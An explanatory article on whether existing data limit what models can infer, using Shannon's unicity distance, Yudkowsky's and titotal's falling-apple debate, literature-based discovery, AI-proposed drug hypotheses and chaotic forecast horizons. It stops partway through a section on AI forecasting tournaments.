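# How far existing data limits what a learned model can infer

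## What it means for a model to go beyond its data

A machine-learning model reaches its data limit when the examples it learned from do not settle the answer to a question, so no improvement to the model itself would let it answer reliably. Researchers disagree about where that limit lies. The disagreement matters to science, where many people hope that models will find cures and laws of nature in existing records. It also matters to forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), because a system that needs new observations must wait for people or machines to make them.

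### How a model learns from examples

A model is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program gives the model an example, compares its output with the correct one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this millions or billions of times. For a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, the examples are stretches of text, and the correct output is the word or word fragment that comes next. The training distribution is the range of cases the examples came from, together with how often each kind of case occurs. A case unlike those the model trained on is out of distribution.

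Any finite set of examples fits many rules that disagree on other inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a small case of this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 transformers (the type of neural network inside most LLMs) to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules gave the correct label for all one million training strings. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing parenthesis must also pair with an earlier opening one. The training set contained only strings that satisfy both rules, such as `(())`, or neither, such as `(()`. The researchers kept all strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as `))((`, for the test.

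Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those it was trained on. On the test strings, some networks followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a few used only the first symbol. Single-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Two-layer networks learned it more often than three-layer ones, and for both, the outcome could depend on the random numbers used to start training.

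Neither group can be called right, because the question was underdetermined, meaning that the data allowed two or more different answers. Each network's answer depended on its inductive bias, its preference for some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Statisticians express such a preference as a prior, the probability assigned to each hypothesis before seeing the data. A learner needs some bias to infer anything about cases it has not seen, but that bias can lead it to the wrong answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared learners that read the whole record of their own reasoning with learners that solve each subtask in isolation. Those that read the whole record could represent the correct rule, but simplicity bias led them to a shortcut that relied on text outside the subtask and failed when that text changed.

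### Three meanings of "beyond the data"

In the most ordinary sense, a model goes beyond its data when it applies a rule illustrated by its examples to a new case. Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, trained a network to solve cryptograms, puzzles in which each letter of a text stands for some other letter. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to map the alphabet onto itself. A network trained on texts encrypted with about 1,500 of these ciphers could decode texts encrypted with new ones, but a network trained on 1,000 could not.

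People also use the phrase for a conclusion that the data imply but never state. For example, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes further training of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on about 5,000 statements of the distance and direction between a place labelled only "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Afterwards, the model could identify the place as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, although no training document contained the answers. The researchers called the ability unreliable, and in a similar task the model failed to learn certain mathematical functions.

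A model can therefore fail to draw a conclusion that its data implies. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models could combine two invented facts they had just learned only if they could reason in writing, but could succeed without doing so when one of the facts came from the real world. Newer models do moderately well with facts they already know. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, got 60% of two-step questions right and 34% of three-step ones. These questions relied on familiar facts, so the results do not contradict the earlier finding about two invented ones.

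The last and most demanding meaning is knowledge of something that the data leave open. A network trained on the ambiguous parentheses may happen to follow the rule its makers intended, but it has no information that would confirm this.

Most disputes about the limits of AI mix these meanings. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) repeats a well-known puzzle from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked why models that have memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He said a moderately intelligent person with such a memory would notice that two known facts about symptoms point to a cure. Noticing the connection means drawing a conclusion that the known facts imply. But however many connections a model proposes, someone may well have to give a cure to patients to find out whether it works.

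The premise also looks dated. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes many claimed discoveries by LLMs given generic prompts, but cautions that human expertise may have gone into choosing the problems, training the models and verifying the solutions. The two sides may also not agree on what counts as a discovery, and RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) expected that difficulty to persist even as the technology improved.

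### A worked example: the substitution cipher

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, calculated roughly how much enciphered text it takes to determine the original message. A substitution cipher always replaces a given letter with the same other letter, and the key is the list of replacements. An eavesdropper has the enciphered text and knows that the original is in English. *Revisiting Unicity Distance* (Lin, 2024) gives the example of the text XYZ, which could stand for CAT or DOG. Even a cleverer eavesdropper could not tell which, because nothing in the three letters favors either word.

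More text leaves fewer possible keys, and how quickly depends on the size of the key and the predictability of English. Both can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With 26! equally likely keys, the key holds log₂(26!), or about 88.4 bits. If all letters were equally likely and independent, each letter of text would carry log₂(26), or about 4.7 bits. English letters carry much less because the letters around them make them easier to predict (a *u* nearly always follows a *q*), and the conventional figure is 1.5 bits. The difference, 3.2 bits a letter, is the redundancy of English.

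There are about 2^(4.7N) strings of N letters, and about 2^(1.5N) of them are plausible English. A wrong key turns the enciphered text into what is close to a random string, which passes for English with probability 2^(−3.2N). Since there are about 2^88.4 wrong keys, the expected number of them that yield plausible English is

2^(88.4 − 3.2N)

This number falls to one when 3.2N equals 88.4, or N = 27.6 letters. Shannon named this length the unicity distance in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. In general, it is the information in the key divided by the redundancy per letter.

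| Letters of enciphered text | Expected number of false keys |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 20 | about 22 million |
| 28 | about 0.4 |
| 40 | about 10⁻¹² |

Experience with real ciphers fits this fairly well. Shannon reported that it is usually easy to find several solutions for 20 letters of ciphertext, but that 30 letters nearly always have only one.

The figure of 28 is still only a rough estimate. Shannon used a lower redundancy, about 2.3 bits a letter, which with the full key would give 38 letters. He got 27 because he also allowed for the fact that the key doesn't matter for letters a short message never uses. The modern calculation ignores this but uses a redundancy typical of long texts, so its two simplifications partly cancel. The redundancy also isn't constant. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, cite an estimate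 of about 1 bit of information a letter, which would shorten the distance to about 24 letters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that for ordinary prose the estimate keeps falling as a language model reads more context, out to about 10,000 characters, which is far more than a 28-letter message contains.

A more serious objection is that the formula counts keys, whereas the eavesdropper wants the message. Lin compared every passage in six well-known novels with every other and found that 18 letters were enough to single out more than 99% of the passages. That result assumes the eavesdropper knows the message comes from one of the six books, which is a very strong prior. Anyone who had to consider the whole of English would face many more candidates, so how much data is enough depends on what the reasoner already knows.

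Below the unicity distance, even perfect reasoning can lead to the wrong answer. Shannon showed this with a simpler cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places and so has only 26 keys. His message began with the letters CREAS, from the middle of the word "increases". After four letters, the most probable reading was PERN, at 63%, against 37% for the correct CREA. An ideal reasoner would justifiably have picked PERN at that point, but the fifth letter ruled it out. The formula gives a poor estimate for this cipher, only 1.5 letters according to Pommerening's *Theoretical Security*. Neural networks face the same limit. The network that Shen and Smith trained often made five or more errors in texts of under 30 characters, but at around 75 characters it made at most one error in over 90% of texts.

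Above the unicity distance, the answer is fixed, and an eavesdropper with enough computing time could find it by trying every key. Shannon noted that the work is greatest just past this threshold and decreases with more text, so extra data remain useful even when they are no longer necessary. The Zodiac Killer left a 340-character message that nobody could read for decades. *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (2024) reports that the message was well beyond the estimated unicity distance for that type of cipher, which means it was always long enough to determine its solution. Some scientific problems, such as protein structure, are similar.

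For some ciphers, no amount of enciphered text is enough to determine the key. If the message were in an artificial language whose letters were all equally likely and independent, every key would produce an acceptable reading, so an eavesdropper could not rule any out. The key would then not be identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the given kind would not determine it under the stated assumptions. Much of the mathematics of cause and effect concerns which quantities are identifiable.

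### Why a question stays open

The simplest reason data limits what a model can infer is that there are too few examples. Fifteen letters of enciphered text can be read in many ways, and more text from the same source will rule out the wrong readings. A strong prior can also rule out some of them, as the six novels did for Lin's eavesdropper. Sample efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

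More data of the same sort does not help when the data lack coverage, meaning that they contain no examples of the relevant kind. The parentheses networks were trained on a million strings, and another million of the same sort would still have fit both rules equally well, but a single labelled `))((` would have distinguished them. The cipher example also lacks coverage. ATTACKATDAWN uses seven letters, so even a person who has both the message and its enciphered form learns nothing about how the key arranges the other 19.

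Sometimes the data cover the right cases but omit a cause. Suppose hospital records do not include whether patients smoke. Two patients with identical records may fare very differently, and no model can tell them apart from those records, however many others it has trained on. The error that remains for even the best predictor given the same measurements is called irreducible uncertainty. It is irreducible only with those measurements, and adding another, such as whether the patient smokes, could remove much of it.

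The limits set by chance and chaos are harder to remove. In another experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, models trained on single coin flips learned to report whether a coin was biased. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that has learned this figure exactly can still mispredict about 30% of the flips. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present state grow until detailed forecasts are useless, even if the forecaster knows the governing laws. Better instruments make detailed forecasts useful for somewhat longer, but they don't help predict the flips of a fair coin.

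Much of the disagreement over data limits is about which of these reasons explains a poor score on a prediction task, since the score alone does not show this. One view is that existing data hold far more than anyone has drawn from them, so more capable models could discover a great deal without new observations. A second is that missing observations set the limit, and more intelligence soon stops helping because the existing records cannot settle the remaining questions. A third is that a model can at best match the people it learned from. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026) makes a milder claim, that models trained on human judgement rarely get past the limits of human expertise. The fourth is that AI can produce the data it lacks, through experiments or as synthetic data (training data made by a program or model instead of collected from people or the world), and use a verifier, such as a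 proof checker or the rules of a game, to check answers that are not known in advance.

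## The view that existing data hold far more than anyone has drawn from them

Some writers think a more capable reasoner could learn far more from existing records than people have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, made a well-known case for this in *That Alien Message* (2008), mostly through a short story.

### The flickering stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star per second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as the 1s and 0s of a possible message, which stops after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits.

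Analysts soon find structure in the sequence. Each group of 32 bits closely resembles the next, and the sequence starts to roughly repeat after 512 groups, which suggests a grid 512 cells wide and 256 high. After years of work, two theories remain. The grid may be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may be a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that update by a fixed rule. Teachers show bright students only the first 32 rows and test how well their theories predict the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit the data they came from.

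Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits count decisively against the automaton theories. The objects have moved slightly. The third grid shows how their motion is changing, which forces a major revision of the physics, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected. The grids turn out to be frames of a video from slow-witted aliens who seem to be running our universe as a simulation. Humans work out the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the aliens' computer network and build machines in their world. This takes half a billion years for humanity but three days for the aliens.

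Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence, a reasoner far beyond human ability that correctly revises its probabilities after each observation, could think of general relativity by the third webcam frame of a falling apple. Two frames show the apple's speed, and a third shows that the speed is changing. The superintelligence might even guess the theory from one frame, if it could see how a blade of grass bends. It would be considering general relativity only as a hypothesis, perhaps while still favoring Newton's account.

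The story illustrates the view but cannot be evidence for it, because Yudkowsky invented a universe whose laws are simple enough to find. New observations also matter more in the story than its moral suggests. After years of brilliant work on the first grid, two theories remained, and about two minutes of new data were enough to decide between them.

### How much one bit can rule out

Yudkowsky accepts that a finite amount of data sets a limit on what anyone can deduce. He puts it this way: one further bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every hypothesis makes a definite prediction of the next bit, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 have a share *p* of the total probability. The bit will be 1 with probability *p*, which rules out the other hypotheses, with their share of 1 − *p*. It will be 0 with probability 1 − *p*,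 which rules out a share of *p*. The expected share ruled out is therefore

2*p*(1 − *p*)

The share of probability that one bit can be expected to eliminate is greatest when *p*, the probability that the bit is 1, is one half. The expected share is then also one half. If *p* is 0.9, it is only 0.18, because a 0 would eliminate 90% of the probability but has only a 10% chance of occurring. Even if every bit eliminates half the probability, singling out one of a million equally likely hypotheses takes about 20 bits.

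Many bits are much less informative. A redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity reveals nothing about it. Shannon's eavesdropper received 4.7 bits with each enciphered letter, but only 3.2 of them helped to find the key.

Yudkowsky argues that the existence of a bound on what can be inferred from data doesn't mean the bound is near what humans already achieve. The power of a supernova is also bounded, he points out, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it.

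### Solomonoff induction

To show how high the bound might be, Yudkowsky refers to Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler hypotheses count for more. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. The method discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far, and the remaining programs predict the next bit by a weighted vote.

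If a program of *L* bits generates the data, this prior limits how often the method can favor the wrong bit. The method never discards that program, so the total weight of the surviving programs never falls below 2^(−L). Whenever the method gives the correct next bit a probability of less than one half, the surviving weight falls by more than half, which can happen at most *L* times, however long the data continue. If the program is 3,000 bits long, the method will favor the wrong bit at most 3,000 times.

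No machine can carry out this method. Some programs run forever without producing another bit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer can keep finding programs that match the data, but there is no way to tell whether it has found them all or how close its estimate is to the right one. Even trying programs one at a time is impractical, because there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs of exactly 300 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so the choice of language can favor one hypothesis over another when data are scarce.

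Yudkowsky presents the method as an upper limit and does not propose to build it. He would bet, although not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to it. Data can therefore contain an answer that no one is able to extract, as the Zodiac Killer's cipher did for decades.

### Counting the bits in a falling apple

A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits, so three frames hold about 22 million. A law of physics, written as an equation with its terms defined, might take 500 characters, or 4,000 bits at 8 bits a character. Even compressed a hundredfold, the three frames would hold more than 50 times as many bits as the law.

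The frames therefore contain enough bits, and the dispute is over whether those bits carry information about the law of gravity. Most record the colour of the apple, the lighting and random errors in the camera's sensor, but a few record the fall. At 30 frames a second, gravity makes the apple drop about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second, and a webcam close enough to the apple could detect this. However, Newton's theory and Einstein's predict practically the same figure, and a physicist later argued against the example on the grounds that such frames can do little to distinguish between theories.

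Yudkowsky's narrower claim can survive this, because a reasoner can consider a theory without evidence that favors it. He notes that Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it, and he argues that the physics of our universe is not very complicated in absolute terms. But then the idea of general relativity comes mostly from the reasoner's preference for simple mathematics, and little of it comes from the apple. A simple law is also only part of what someone might want to know. A reasoner could not learn from an equation of gravity what a dog is or which proteins a liver cell makes, and a program that reproduced such facts would need to include a great deal about the world's history as well as its laws.

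### Two literatures that nobody had joined

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found more practical evidence that people miss much of what their own records contain. He coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for published findings whose significance goes unnoticed because researchers in separate fields do not read each other's work. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, a review of his legacy, notes that he was not a physician. But in 1986 he proposed a treatment for Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes spasm.

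Swanson linked two sets of articles through a topic they shared. According to *EpiphaNet*, which describes a tool for such searches, a few reports on Raynaud's patients mentioned thicker blood and stiffer red blood cells. Articles on diet, which did not mention Raynaud's in their titles, showed that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Specialists in each field knew their half, but Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, says that nobody had proposed the connection. He also reports that researchers at Albany Medical College had since run a controlled trial in 32 patients and concluded that fish oil might help patients tolerate cold and delay the spasms. The trial was small and its conclusion cautious, but it supported a hypothesis that had come entirely from reading published articles.

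Swanson found other neglected links, including one between magnesium and migraine. But the literature implies a very large number of links, most of them of unknown value. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked the topics indirectly linked to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th by the number of shared connections and 1,512th by a statistical measure of their strength. Magnesium ranked higher on the list for migraine, at 166th and 458th. A program relying on such measures would have put more than a thousand other ideas ahead of fish oil, which was a good one, and a clinical trial of each would be impractical. Swanson had not searched in this way, so the rankings do not measure how well he chose.

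### Facts scattered across training text

Language models can join scattered evidence during training without being told which pieces belong together. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 was trained on statements about distances to a hidden city, then named the city correctly 56% of the time, averaged over Paris and four other cities. It failed at the same task when it was given up to 200 of these statements in its prompt and could not reason in writing. This suggests that the model had worked out the city's identity during training rather than when asked.

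The coin experiment shows that models can learn from evidence spread thinly across many flips. Some models were trained on flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and others on flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. A single flip carries only about 0.01 bit of information about which coin produced it, and the researchers calculated that telling the coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' direct answers were not very accurate, but the probabilities they gave to the two options identified the correct coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4, a larger model.

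In each case the researchers knew the answer and built a dataset around it. They acknowledge that ordinary training text is more varied and contains many irrelevant documents, which could make the same inference harder. A model may also need to judge which text to believe. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models absorbed more from a source if other training examples agreed with it. None of these experiments shows how often a model discovers an important fact that nobody planted.

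### Hypotheses that AI systems drew from existing records

The closest match between an AI hypothesis and a laboratory result came on a question that one team had already answered. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. They found that pieces of bacterial DNA can acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. In 2024, before publishing this, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several AI agents develop and rank hypotheses. According to Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, Co-Scientist returned five explanations within two days, and the first was the one his team had reached.

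Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that the team chose a question it had already answered because checking new answers might take years. Penadés has said that everything needed to reach the answer was already available in separate publications, and the system had received his team's 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The researchers had at first assumed that the tails came only from viruses infecting the same cell, and Co-Scientist may have succeeded partly because it was not limited by that assumption.

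A later test involved drugs whose effect was not known in advance. In *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist to help find existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. It recommended three that act on the proteins controlling which genes are active. Two reduced scarring in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory. Google DeepMind (2026) adds that Gary Peltz, the Stanford geneticist who led the work, had chosen two other drugs because they were prominent in the literature on liver scarring, and that neither helped.

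The comparison is encouraging, but it covers only five drugs. If exactly two of them work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time. The drugs were existing medicines that other scientists had already studied, so Co-Scientist's contribution was to pick them out for this disease.

Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also found a new use for an existing drug, in this case for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in old age. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, the system proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to engulf debris and selected ripasudil, which laboratory tests supported. Doctors already used ripasudil for glaucoma, another eye disease. Ghareeb (2026), in *Robin*, reports that the team also tested Robin's ideas in cells taken from human retinas. Such tests are still far from showing a benefit in patients.

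Some readers called the idea obvious in retrospect, and The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that Robin's makers did not consider it a bold leap either. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses from Robin and Co-Scientist as largely straightforward. These assessments count against claims of great originality, but they fit the view that existing records are under-read. If useful links are easy to see once someone points them out, there may be many more that nobody has had time to look for.

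Like papers, raw data can go unread. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude models had found an unfamiliar system in existing DNA data. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed short DNA repeats beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. This arrangement is similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

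Other researchers already knew at least part of this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic's claim to novelty rests on the repeats and an additional protein. A team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports a complaint from a University of Copenhagen biologist, who says that his group had given Claude details of its research and that the announced finding matched the group's work. If Claude drew on those exchanges, the case is weaker evidence that the answer was already in the DNA database. The system's function remains unknown, although Anthropic says that early laboratory experiments suggest it may be programmable, as CRISPR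 is.

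## The view that missing observations, not missing intelligence, set the limit

Co-Scientist and Robin chose drugs by reading, but only laboratory tests could show whether the drugs worked. Some writers think that most open questions depend on new observations. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists the need for data as one of the limits on intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A computational physicist who writes as titotal made a detailed case for this view in 2023, in reply to Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple.

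### What a falling apple leaves open

titotal takes the claim to be about evidence. A monkey at a typewriter might produce Newton's equations, he notes, but it would not have deduced them. He agrees that the first few frames would teach a reasoner a great deal. One frame rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. A second, in which the apple has turned slightly, suggests a solid object, because the markings near the middle of the red patch have moved further than those at its edge.

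Each frame after the first few adds less information, because it mostly repeats earlier frames. If 20 frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the 21st adds little. As an extreme case, titotal notes that a 400-megapixel photograph of a dark room, taken with the lens cap on, would add almost nothing.

More frames would measure the acceleration more precisely, but many laws predict the same acceleration. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or attract objects through an unseen property similar to electric charge. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, requires a body outside the picture more than 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. Two apples dropped side by side would seem to count against Newton, because they fall in parallel without visibly approaching each other.

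Even if a reasoner somehow concluded that masses attract each other, it would not know how the force weakens with distance. During a one-metre fall, the apple's distance from the Earth's centre shrinks by about one part in 6.4 million. Under Newton's law, in which the force weakens with the square of the distance, the acceleration would grow by about 0.00003%. If the force weakened with the cube instead, the acceleration would grow by about 0.00005%, a difference too small for any webcam to record.

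### Why gravity needed its own experiment

The pull of one apple on another would be more direct evidence that masses attract. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. Newton's law gives the force between them, where *G* is the measured strength of gravity:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, so each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, apparently because he did not divide by the mass. He also says that the apples would take five days to collide in empty space, but they would take about 30 hours. His point still holds, because if a webcam's 640 pixels span one metre, each pixel covers more than a million times the distance that an apple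 moves in ten seconds.

By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational force between two neighbouring apples. Averaging over a vast number of videos would cancel out random gusts, but not a steady effect. The apples change the flow of air around them, and if this draws them together slightly, no amount of footage can separate the effect from gravity.

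The English physicist Henry Cavendish solved this problem in 1798 with equipment built for the purpose. He hung a rod with a small lead ball at each end from a thin wire, and placed lead balls of about 160 kilograms nearby. Because the rod hung level, the Earth's pull could not turn it, but the sideways pull of the large balls could. He shut the apparatus in a room to keep out draughts and watched it through telescopes from outside. The force he detected was about one part in 50 million of a small ball's weight, while the pull between titotal's apples is about one part in 370 billion of an apple's weight. titotal concludes that nobody could do such an experiment by accident, so ordinary footage will not contain one.

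Distinguishing Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's also took special measurements. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and the pull of the other planets accounts for all but a small part of the rotation. titotal gives this remainder as 38 arcseconds a century, which was the first estimate, made by the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier in 1859. The accepted figure is about 43 arcseconds, or roughly a hundredth of a degree.

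However, Mercury's orbit also shows that intelligence can be what is missing. Generations of work with telescopes had put the discrepancy in the astronomical record, but another 56 years passed, during which some astronomers looked for an undiscovered planet, before Einstein explained it in 1915.

### Replies to titotal

Some readers objected that a reasoner need not rely on the pixels alone, because it could also ask which laws of physics would produce apples, grass and someone to build a camera. One commenter argued that Newton's mechanics would fail this test because it cannot support the chemistry and nuclear reactions that living things depend on. titotal answered that the apple and grass in his essay were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's theory. Another commenter replied that whoever makes such pictures must live in a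 universe that allows intelligent life. This may be true, but to use it the reasoner would have to calculate which possible laws give rise to life, and nobody knows how to do that.

Others turned to Solomonoff induction, the ideal method that Yudkowsky used as an upper limit. A program that reproduces the webcam's pixels needs both the laws of physics and rules that link those laws to the pixels, including a description of the planet, the apple and the camera's position. One commenter guessed that the laws would take less than a kilobyte and the linking rules perhaps a megabyte, which is less than the frames contain. Another pointed out that the method penalises each bit of linking rule as heavily as each bit of law, so it might rank more complicated laws higher if they are easier to link to the pixels.

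This penalty can be large. Suppose one program makes everything on the screen drop at a fixed acceleration, while another contains Newton's law and an unseen planet and is 100 bits longer. The second program starts with 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, of the first one's weight. If both reproduce the three frames equally well, the frames don't change that ratio. A wider view might change it, because a planet could also explain the horizon or the movement of the Sun.

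Readers also disputed whether Newton's theory is simpler than Einstein's. One argued that Einstein's equation is short and natural to a mind used to the mathematics of curved spaces, even if calculating with it is slow. titotal conceded that someone who knew the physics of Einstein's time could reasonably call general relativity the simpler theory. But that physics included decades of measurements of light, electricity and magnetism, which a reasoner with three frames would not have.

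A reply that limits the argument more is that no real system would start from three frames. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, agrees with titotal that the frames hold too little information. But it rejects the idea of a superintelligence that knows nothing, on the grounds that intelligence consists largely of accumulated knowledge that a system can reuse.

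titotal also accepts that a real system would be much less constrained than the one in his example. A model trained on physics textbooks has Cavendish's result and Mercury's orbit, and could recognise a falling apple at once. His argument therefore applies mainly to questions beyond recorded science, where nobody has yet built the equivalent of Cavendish's balance.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

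Missing observations also limit predictions of the future. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object, and so was uncertain of nothing. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply that approximate knowledge of the present is not enough to predict a chaotic system.

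Errors in such a system grow exponentially. After a time *t*, an initial error is about e^(λ*t*) times as large, where λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size that its user can tolerate. Solving for *t* gives the forecast horizon:

*t* = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. If the initial error is 0.1 °C and the user can tolerate 3.2 °C, the error can double five times before reaching that limit, so the horizon is ten days.

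| Initial error | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 10 days |
| 0.01 °C | about 17 days |
| 0.001 °C | about 23 days |
| 0.0001 °C | about 30 days |

A thousandfold better measurement therefore extends the forecast by about 20 days, and another 20 days would require a further thousandfold improvement.

In the real atmosphere, better measurements extend forecasts by less than in this example. They capture smaller features, such as individual clouds, and errors in these grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so each improvement adds less time than the last. Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical climate. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, forecasts become random at about 15 days.

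More intelligence cannot change λ, which is a property of the atmosphere. It could produce a more accurate simulation, or a better estimate of current conditions from the same instruments, but the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of such improvements. Some error will always remain, because heat and quantum effects make the motion of atoms uncertain.

Some features of chaotic systems are still predictable. A forecaster can estimate a season's average rainfall even when they can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day three months away. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed, although in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably. They also suspect that chaos makes some human behaviour impossible to predict. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but researchers do not know whether this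 affects the brain as a whole.

### How predictable world events are

Similar limits may apply to elections, wars and prices. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts cannot be reduced and that skilled people are already near the limit.

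A common way of scoring forecasts shows what this would look like. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything that anyone could know. The best possible forecaster says 70% and can expect a score of

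0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Suppose the available data can support no better forecast than a 70% chance that an event will happen, and that this is the true chance. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. One who says 60% can expect 0.22, and one who says 50% will always score 0.25. On questions like this, a superintelligence could beat the forecaster who says 60% by only 0.01 on average, and it would take many questions to distinguish that lead from luck.

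Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses evidence for such a limit from Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The markets did only about 3% better than simple statistical models at predicting sports results, and 6% better at predicting film takings. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that sports leagues try to make results unpredictable, for example by using salary caps to keep teams evenly matched. The markets beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points on sports, while professional forecasters beat that guess by 0.13 on Metaculus, a forecasting website with many questions about geopolitics.

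Since a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25, the professionals' average is about 0.12. Nobody knows how much of this error is irreducible. Alexander gives a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best people and a 30% chance that it will level off at or slightly above their standard.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

Metaculus has compared professional forecasters with AI since 2024. The AI entrants, or bots, search for relevant news and use LLMs to estimate probabilities. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten professionals had three days to forecast each of 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The organisers chose the ten bots that had done best on other questions and combined their forecasts into one team forecast, then combined the professionals' forecasts in the same way.

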